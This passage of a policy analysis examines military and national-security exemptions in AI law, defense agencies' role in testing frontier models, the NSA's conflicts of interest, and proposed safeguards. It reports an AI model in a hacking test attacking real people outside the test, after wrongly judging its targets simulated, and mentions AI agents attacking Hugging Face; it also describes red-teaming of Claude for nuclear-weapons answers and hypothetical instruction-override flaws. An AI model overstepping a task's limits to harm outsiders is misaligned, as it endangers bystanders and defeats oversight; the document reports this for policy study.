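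The governments argued that the EU lacked the legal power to go further. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone. The AI Act's Recital 24 also cites the special character of defense policy, which member states mostly decide together by unanimous vote. EU data-protection law already had a similar limit before the AI Act.

The treaty argument supports a military exemption better than it supports the final text. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's top court ruled that a government can't escape EU law simply by citing national security. The government had required telephone and internet companies to hand over customer data, and the court held that EU law covers what a state makes private companies do, as distinct from what the state does itself. The AI Act's exemption doesn't make that distinction.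 Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the Act back into line with the case law, and notes how hard it is to separate national security, which is exempt, from ordinary public security, which is not.

The national-security part of the exemption is a plausible case of weak capture. It departed from the Commission's draft, governments pursued it partly behind closed doors, and the treaty did not clearly require all of it. The military part is a poor candidate because it was in the first draft and elected legislators openly approved it. The Council of Europe's exclusion for defense is an even poorer candidate because it follows from a rule about 70 years older than AI laws.

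### Why exempt the military at all?

The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. A product-safety law would also fit some weapons badly. The Act requires high-risk systems to minimize risks to health and safety, but an anti-tank missile is meant to harm the people it hits.

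This justification doesn't extend to domestic intelligence work. The laws of war govern armed conflict, so they don't apply when an agency searches its own citizens' messages in peacetime. National surveillance laws and the European Convention on Human Rights do apply, but they mostly concern whether the state may collect information and contain few rules on how accurate a system must be when it analyzes it.

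Secrecy is a better argument for exempting military and intelligence systems from some duties than from all of them. If a government had to publish a description of the system that picks its missile targets, an enemy could use that description to hide. But the EU AI Act already protects some sensitive uses that it covers. Police and border forces register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. A similar arrangement for intelligence agencies would let a cleared inspector check a system without revealing it to its targets.

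An army may also be unable to wait months for an assessment. If the enemy finds a way to jam its drones, it may need new software that night. The EU already lets police start using a high-risk system without prior authorization in an emergency, provided they request authorization without undue delay. A similar exception for the military would address much of its concern about speed, though an army at war might need the exception so often that the normal rule would rarely apply.

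By Stigler's tariff test, the secrecy and speed arguments justify delayed or confidential duties for many systems, but they justify complete exclusion mainly for weapons and for operations in which any outside check would be dangerous. The old exemption from broadcasting aircraft positions was also too broad, since it covered evaluation flights as well as secret missions.

The case for narrower exemptions is also stronger for AI than for most military equipment, because civilians and soldiers often use the same product. For example, the AI Act forbids police to use live face recognition in a train station except for a few serious purposes, and normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use first. If an intelligence agency connected the same software to the same cameras for national security, the Act would impose neither restriction. Travelers would face the same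 risk of a false match, but they might be less likely to find out about it.

A company could also use the exemption to escape its own duties, by describing a product as a national-security tool to avoid compliance costs and then looking for police customers later. The Act would apply once the police used the product, but a regulator would first have to learn of that use. The word "exclusively" in the exemption guards against this only if someone outside the agency can check the claim.

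### What still applies to exempt uses

Military uses exempt from AI laws are still subject to the laws of war, human-rights treaties, and policies that governments have adopted for their own forces. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" to AI and Britain's requirement of "appropriate human oversight". It also notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join the statement. These standards leave officers a lot of discretion, and people outside the forces generally can't enforce them.

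The best-known American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The department issued the current version in January 2023, and AGORA reproduces it as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or group of targets and the weapon then attacks.

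The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, including the department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before troops get them. Human-supervised weapons that intercept incoming missiles at a base or on a ship are exempt from this review.

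The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons leave gaps. Suppose software scans drone video and recommends 50 targets, and an officer approves each one after a five-second look. Because the officer is treated as having chosen the targets, the missiles that hit them count as semi-autonomous and can avoid senior review, even though the software did most of the choosing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the definitions over rewriting them completely, and notes that people routinely confuse the existing categories.

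Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to their dangers. It pointed out that officials can waive the senior review and that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that the Defense Department uses to break into foreign networks. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the review process.

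### The 2026 rewrite

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, gave the defense secretary until September 3 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. No new version had publicly appeared by early December. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily built system to cause an accident, and that the host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights.

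The rewrite is not necessarily a retreat. Michael Horowitz was responsible for updating the directive in 2022 as a Pentagon official under President Biden. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations), he wrote that officials had already expected an update and that a clearer text could help the public understand a document meant for internal use. He saw more continuity than change in NSPM-11, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy that depends on accountability.

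NSPM-11 also changed the rules for national security systems, which M-25-21 does not cover. The Biden White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had come with a framework for these systems. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the framework banned some uses, listed high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 rescinds the framework without supplying another.

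Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director the same 90 days to write a replacement policy for AI in these systems, including reporting requirements. Under the White House memorandum, this policy should match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate." If the policy copied M-25-21's requirements for testing and human oversight, the exemption would lose much of its practical effect. But the qualifier lets the committee and the budget director leave out whatever they think doesn't suit military or intelligence work.

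The Defense Department chairs the committee, so a defense customer has a leading role in writing the rules for its own AI. That is normal for military systems, and the budget director's role provides some civilian control. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the published policy may be incomplete.

### Congress's attempt to write rules

The main federal attempt to put such limits into law in 2026 was in the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also incorporated much of a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted the text.

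The committee's version would write the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would have to record how it selected targets. Those records could show whether a wrong strike came from bad data, faulty software or an operator's decision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the text did not detail what human judgment would look like. For example, an officer with five seconds per target might technically have a chance to intervene but too little time to judge whether to do so.

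The bill would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and make DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, responsible for checking that weapons work against an enemy that adapts. The administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. More staff and money for the office would probably matter as much as the new legal duty.

One provision would ban AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also introduced bills, and the committee used substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's version is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so the surveillance gap that Anthropic's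 red line addressed would still be left mostly to older laws and to contracts with an "any lawful use" clause.

According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defense act for fiscal 2026 had already required a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, and had also required a standard way to assess the models the department uses. Congress ordered these rules, but the department writes them and applies them to itself.

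By October 15, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House bill has less on autonomous weapons, so the Senate's rules could be dropped when the two chambers negotiate a final bill. Until Congress enacts similar rules, the defense secretary can loosen the main American policy on autonomous weapons by signing a new version.

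## Does a leading role for defense agencies make AI safer?

Military exemptions keep civilian rules out of defense work, whereas a leading role in testing involves defense agencies in the rules for AI that everyone uses. Whether this makes civilians safer depends largely on the danger, because security agencies know far more than anyone else about some dangers and have little reason to look for others.

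### What only the agencies know

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could test AI for national-security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a company can't write a good test for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons unless it knows which details matter, and many of those are secret.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then listed signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff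 use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked the classifier's answers. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

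Those percentages imply that only about 80 of the prompts, roughly a quarter, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80. In real traffic, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 nuclear conversations, because nearly all of them are harmless. After Anthropic started using the classifier, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to clear them. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic staff who were attacking the system as a routine test and didn't know the classifier was running.

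The classifier for dangerous nuclear chats is good evidence that defense expertise can make a civilian product safer. It is weaker evidence for putting a defense agency in charge, because the NNSA advised while Anthropic built and ran the classifier. The NNSA was also a potential user, since the partnership had been looking for ways to use Claude in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That probably did little harm here, because the NNSA and the public had the same interest in keeping a public chatbot from helping a stranger design a bomb.

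### What a military buyer wants from a model

Armed forces have a direct interest in safe AI. An unreliable model can get soldiers killed, and an enemy that steals a model can study it for weaknesses. Some defense officials have been more cautious than the companies selling to them. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

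Cheverton's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) urges defense agencies to take part in debates about civilian AI rules. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the paper, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored it. Some of its advice would help civilians. Cheverton wants military technical standards to match civilian ones as far as possible and the military to adopt civilian safety tools, particularly where military and civilian aircraft share airspace.

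But Cheverton also worries that limits on AI in policing could hold back tools for covert surveillance or make them more expensive. Rules for general-purpose models could reduce what the military can buy, even where it is exempt. A defense agency could therefore support strict rules on reliability and theft while opposing rules on surveillance. A military customer wants a model that does what its operator intends, which protects the operator more than the people being watched. Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that Claude should be reliable but disagreed about what the Pentagon could use it for.

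Defense agencies might also counterbalance the developers. The NSA employs experts whom a company can't easily mislead, and a developer may let an agency examine a model that it would never open to the public. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or Trump-related projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Career analysts at an intelligence agency are harder to influence that way. They can still face political pressure, though. The Brennan Center also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025.

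The bigger problem with this argument is that developers want to sell to the agencies that would be checking them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that giving the US government early access can help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out. Each company also negotiates alone, so the government can put pressure on one at a time. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A defense agency with contracts to offer may get fuller cooperation than a civilian laboratory would, but neither the agency nor the developer has much reason to publish bad news about the other.

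### The NSA's two missions

The NSA both attacks and defends computer systems, so it may want to use a flaw that it should report. Its record in cryptography suggests that it can handle this conflict by opposing weaknesses that anyone might exploit while accepting those that only a few could. DES resisted an attack that few people knew about, but its key was short enough for the best-equipped agencies to find by trying every possibility. The trapdoor in Dual EC worked only for someone who knew a secret number.

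Suppose NSA testers find two ways to make a popular AI model ignore its instructions. One is a sentence that a teenager could post on a forum. The NSA would want the developer to fix that quickly, because criminals and foreign spies would use it against American companies. The other takes computing power that only a few governments have, and it would work on a foreign ministry that uses the model to sort its email. The NSA could tell the developer, or keep quiet and use the flaw itself. If it keeps quiet, an American bank that uses the same model stays exposed to any other government that finds the flaw. This risk is realistic, because somebody took over the weakness in Juniper's firewalls by changing a single number.

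There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a flaw in an AI model to itself, but classified testing would hide it if the agency had. The NSA's conflict of interest is much stronger for hacking than for other dangers, since a spy agency has no comparable use for a model that teaches strangers to grow a pathogen. Executive Order 14409 bases the NSA's power over frontier models on their hacking ability, the area where the agency has the most expertise but where that conflict is also strongest.

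### The "safety co-option" argument

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worry about a different effect of military involvement. They argue that the urgency of an arms race lowers how much safety people demand.

The argument starts from Chauncey Starr's distinction between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate how many people a technology will kill, but Starr thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how many deaths are tolerable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then try to show that a reactor was safer than that.

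Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers and some AI safety groups have used their own judgment instead, and that they justify accepting more harm by the need to stay ahead of China. They add that developers have changed the meaning of safety terms. In engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular place. Developers now use the term when they claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. If the military buys AI based on such claims, the lower standard could spread to policing, energy and border control.

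The nuclear comparison counters the objection that a country in an arms race can't do careful safety work. Starr helped develop the atomic bomb and later worked out these methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The comparison is limited because his number was for power stations, which the public could debate. Secret weapons programs are a closer match for classified AI, and the public had much less say in them.

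A numerical limit would still help. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce runs from 1–10% in the lowest grade to 0.001–0.01% in the highest. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of dangerous prompts, so on its own it would earn the lowest grade. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has other safeguards and the prompts were artificial. But nobody has publicly said what miss rate would be acceptable, so there is no standard for judging whether 5.2% is good enough.

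The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how risk limits have changed. Its examples come mostly from other people's reporting. Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group, was supposed to develop a way to evaluate large AI models for military use. It tested general abilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and the department followed it with a unit for rapid experiments. The Israeli military used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza even though such models were known to be poor at Arabic. It also estimated how many civilians were in an area from cellphone data, which missed children without phones. These cases show that standards were low, but not that they had once been higher or that an arms race lowered them. Hegseth's 2026 memo, issued the year after the paper came out, supports the argument better than anything in the paper. It ranked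 the risk of moving slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment".

Khlaaf and Myers West treated the danger of AI systems acting against their operators as speculative, but by 2026 government testers had observed it. They want the military to keep its traditional engineering standards, which they consider stricter than the developers' tests. This complicates any case against the military, because on their view a leading role for defense agencies could make AI safer if the agencies insisted on their own standards.

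### Did security work narrow Britain's institute?

A testing body that works closely with defense agencies might concentrate on weapons and hacking and drop everything else. On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising that the institute's work "won't change".

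The table compares the institute's plans before the change with its work afterward. The plans come from the 2023 policy paper and a progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth 2024, in *AI Safety Institute*). Information on the later work comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and the institute's posts up to October 2026.

| Subject | Plans in 2023 and early 2024 | Work since February 2025 |
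|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A priority | A priority, with frequent public reports |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority | A priority, with few public details |
| Fraud and other crime | A small part of work on misuse | A new team that works with the Home Office |
| Loss of control over AI | A priority | A priority, with public reports on misbehavior |
| Manipulation and persuasion | On the list | Public studies of persuasion, flattery and chatbots' advice to voters |
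| Bias and discrimination | On the list | Off the list |
| Privacy | On the list | Not an area of its own |

Coverage of bias was clearly lost. The UK government (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee, ten days after the announcement, that others were dealing with bias and free speech. None of the posts the institute published in its first year had bias or privacy in the title, so it may have given up a plan more than an active program.

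The defense partnership isn't the only possible reason for the change. The government announced the new name days after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A government that wanted good relations with Washington had a stake in whether the institute studied discrimination, while a defense laboratory had no obvious one.

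Research on loss of control survived and grew. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The institute published these findings even though the incident was embarrassing for both it and Anthropic.

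The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) predicted that the partnership would turn the government's attention to the use of frontier AI in defense. The UK institute's publications since then contradict this, as most are about models that the public uses. However, its research agenda says that it can't publish the full scope of its work, so outsiders don't know how much it does for the military.

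The British case is also only a partial test of the claim, because the institute belongs to the science ministry and defense and intelligence bodies are only its partners. Its experience suggests that a well-funded civilian institute can use their expertise without dropping its work on loss of control. It doesn't show that an institute run by an intelligence agency would do the same. The American benchmark, which the NSA helps to build, covers only hacking.

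Another government's security concerns can also restrict British testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the companies agree to such requests, the public loses the testers' reports on misbehavior as well as those on hacking.

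### What else could explain the American changes?

In 2026 the United States gave the NSA power over the label for risky models, paused CAISI's public reports and kept its review framework private. Defense capture would explain some of this, but so would developers' lobbying, White House politics or a real rise in AI's hacking ability, though each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
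|---|---|---|
| Defense capture | The NSA seeks the new powers, protects its own access and keeps it after the danger fades | The NSA gained power over the label, but some of its staff lost access to Mythos 5 |
| Developers' lobbying | Short, voluntary reviews, on terms that large companies help to write | Fits the 30-day limit, but not the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models |
| White House politics | Decisions that depend on advisers and favor, and come before test results | Fits the action against Anthropic, but doesn't explain the choice of the NSA |
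| Rising hacking ability | Action soon after a jump in ability, focused on hacking and applied equally to similar models | Fits the timing and the focus, but not the unpublished framework |

There is strong evidence that AI models have become better at hacking, and some of it comes from outside American politics. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and the doubling was getting faster. Any government might have reacted to this by turning to its best hackers for help.

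A government worried only about hacking would also worry about open models. The British institute found that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the American framework reportedly leaves out all open models, even American ones.

Lobbying helps explain the framework's terms, since the largest developers commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. Lobbying by the industry as a whole can't explain why the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, although a rival could have gained from that.

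Politics explains the withdrawal better. The Brennan Center points out that Commerce acted against Anthropic before the order's classified tests could have started, so their results can't have been the reason. Some observers wondered whether the reason was the company's feud with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied it. If the NSA had captured the testing system, officials at CAISI's successor would probably be reporting informally to the NSA rather than to a White House office.

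These explanations can all be partly true. Models' hacking ability probably explains why the government acted in 2026, lobbying why it asked for only 30 days, and politics why Anthropic suffered most. These decisions can be explained without defense capture, but capture could explain what happens next. If hacking ability drove the change, the reviews should matter less as companies repair the flaws that models find. If the NSA drove it, the agency can be expected to fight to keep its early access even after those repairs.

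## Which safeguards could keep defense customers from controlling the rules?

If the NSA fought to keep early access to AI models after the danger had faded, someone outside the agency would need enough information and authority to refuse. Governments have faced similar problems with cryptography, nuclear power and toxic waste. The safeguards they tried prevented some of the ways an agency with a stake in a rule can control it, but not others.

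### Writing standards in the open

After the Snowden documents exposed Dual EC in 2013, NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review how NIST wrote cryptographic standards. In July 2014 the committee accepted that NIST would keep seeking the NSA's advice, but urged the agency to build enough expertise to reject that advice when necessary. The committee also encouraged public competitions. In March 2016 NIST adopted a new policy that included transparency and openness among its principles.

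Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the reforms made the NSA's role more visible but did not end it. A 2018 NIST standard on sources of randomness lists two NSA employees among its six authors, while the 2006 standard that contained Dual EC listed only NIST staff.

Competitions give outsiders more power than a comment period does. NIST used one in the late 1990s to replace DES, and in December 2016 it invited designs that could withstand a quantum computer, receiving 82. Each team had to explain where the constants in its design came from. Don Johnson was not allowed to explain this about Dual EC's point Q. Anyone could try to break the candidates, and in 2022 a researcher broke one of the finalists with a weekend of computing on a laptop. The ML-KEM standard came out of this process.

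Choosing a standard through a competition makes it much harder for an agency to hide a trapdoor in it, but the agency can still have influence. Bernstein, who had worked on competing designs, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA during the competition. The later dispute over using ML-KEM alone came partly from the NSA's purchasing rules, which no NIST competition could change.

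CAISI, the civilian unit that tests frontier models, could run a similar contest for AI tests. Outside teams would propose ways to measure hacking ability, and rivals would try to show that a model could pass without the skill or fail on purpose. The government could then use the winning method to write secret tasks. The main difficulty is speed. NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for quantum-resistant designs to a standard, and AI tests go out of date far sooner, so a contest would have to finish in months and be repeated often.

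### Separating the jobs

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission made the plutonium and enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also made it responsible for promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commission did not separate promotion from regulation well. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that its environmental rules made "a mockery" of the law. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its laboratories testified that it had disregarded their doubts about the emergency systems meant to keep a reactor core from melting.

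Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in a 1974 law that took effect in January 1975. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors, and the weapons plants went to a research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The new regulator had almost no authority over those plants, so the agency that ran them still judged most of their safety. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The Hanford site in Washington State still has tens of millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. In 1988 Congress created a safety board for the weapons plants, but the board can only make recommendations.

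The Navy's reactors also stayed outside the new regulator's control, and the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. One likely reason is that a submarine's crew lives beside its reactor, so the Navy bears much of the risk of its own mistakes. At Rocky Flats and Hanford, much of the risk fell on workers and neighbors. Similarly, a military agency has a strong incentive to be careful with an AI model that could kill its own troops, but a weaker one if the likely victims are civilians.

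Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models count as covered, while the agency wants to buy and use such models. The 1974 law suggests separating those roles. The NSA could keep writing the secret hacking tasks while a civilian office set the threshold and applied the "covered" label. That would limit the agency's ability to judge products it wants to buy, though it would still influence the scores by writing the tasks.

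In December 2013, President Obama's review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, so that people whose job was to fix security flaws would not work for people who wanted to use them. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, partly because each learns from the other. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019 but kept it under the NSA director.

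Giving the job to the Commerce Department would create a different conflict, because Commerce promotes American industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research center there that would evaluate AI models and help keep US companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions". A center with both tasks could hesitate to publish poor test results for an American model. Unless Commerce separated its testers from its trade promoters, the change would replace a risk of capture by defense customers with a risk of capture by developers.

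### Who would check the NSA's work?

Another proposal would give the security agencies a second opinion. Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run organizations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

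Liu suggests four candidates:

- the MITRE National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

All four have secure facilities and experience with AI or cybersecurity. They take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they would have no financial reason to keep a model off the list.

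They do depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors all four. The NSA directly sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, so that center would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. Federal rules limit each sponsoring agreement to five years, after which the sponsor decides whether to renew it. A center that repeatedly embarrassed the NSA would have to worry about renewal.

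The proposal would still improve on the current arrangement. Engineers at these centers have professional reputations to protect, and they could find a badly designed task or scoring error that the NSA had missed. Insiders can also expose bias, as Colonel Burton did with the Army's Bradley tests. But Burton's objections mattered because Congress took them up, whereas Liu's assessors would report to the agencies whose decisions they were reviewing.

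The assessors would be more independent if a civilian agency chose and paid them, and if any written disagreement they had with the NSA went automatically to the congressional intelligence committees. NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity research center that MITRE runs, so NIST might not have to build an assessment organization from nothing. MITRE's Defense Department work would still give it a reason to soften its disagreements with the NSA, so the automatic report to Congress would matter more than the choice of sponsor.

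The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors that doesn't exist yet. The paper was commenting on a plan that would require CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline. An office with too few staff to meet its deadlines would therefore provide little protection.

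Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organizations that get a model early. For example, a company might qualify if it runs a power grid and can repair a software flaw within days. Publishing the criteria would let a rejected hospital argue that it qualified and make it harder for any agency to reward a favored contractor with early access.

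### Publishing the criteria and auditing the results

Export controls show how a government can publish a rule and still keep its methods secret. For decades, regulators published rules that based license requirements for encryption products partly on key length, while the government kept its ability to break codes classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the same approach for frontier AI. A public threshold might cover any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help. Developers could roughly predict whether a model would qualify.

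A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, because a developer knows the figure before training starts. The EU uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the previous federal threshold was ten times higher. But De Mooy points out that additional training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without putting it over the threshold. Regulators could use computing power to help choose which models to examine, but they would need a capability test to determine which are dangerous.

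De Mooy also wants a review to end in release unless the government cites a legal power to restrict the model and explains its reasons. This would stop an agency from turning an open-ended review into a veto, which military objections to new uses of radio spectrum have sometimes become. But a dangerous model might be released because the testers ran out of time, so the deadline is only safe if they have enough staff.

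Annual figures on the reviews would help outsiders judge the labels. If the NSA reported that it had labeled six models, while public hacking tests showed a dozen with similar ability, outsiders could ask why the other six had not been labeled. If an agency failed to report, De Mooy would require notice to an inspector general or Congress, and would eventually let the review program lapse unless legislators renewed it.

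Some senators have already asked for part of this. On August 3, 2026, they requested an unclassified explanation, within 30 days, of the standards and legal powers behind limits on AI models (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The next day, Senator Warner's office called the standards opaque in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and sees more classified information than most legislators, so legislators probably lack information about the standards too, not just the public.

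GAO could check the figures, much as it checked the Army's Bradley tests, but it has less access to intelligence agencies. A 2011 intelligence directive tells agencies to cooperate with GAO generally, but excludes most reviews of core intelligence activities, including analytical techniques. The NSA could argue that this exclusion covers its benchmark. A law giving GAO access to the benchmark would resolve that question, and auditors could report the results to Congress in classified form.

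### What Congress could put into law

An executive order can't bind the next president, and agencies can rewrite most of their own policies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to enforce security standards on AI developers and concludes that legislation gives regulators the strongest authority and the widest reach, at the highest cost to industry. The legislation it describes would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. Purchasing rules would reach only companies that choose to sell to the government, and strict rules might drive some of those companies away.

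Congress had several relevant bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December, as far as public reports show.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems | Pending in August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents | Pending in August |
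| FRONTIER Act | Regulate frontier AI; one sponsor of changes wanted rules on containing AI systems | Awaiting committee amendments in late August |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Make large Pentagon AI contractors report incidents and security practices | Proposed by October |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 | In the Senate committee's version, set rules for autonomous weapons and expand the duties of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office | Passed by the House; unfinished in the Senate |

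Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add the language after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

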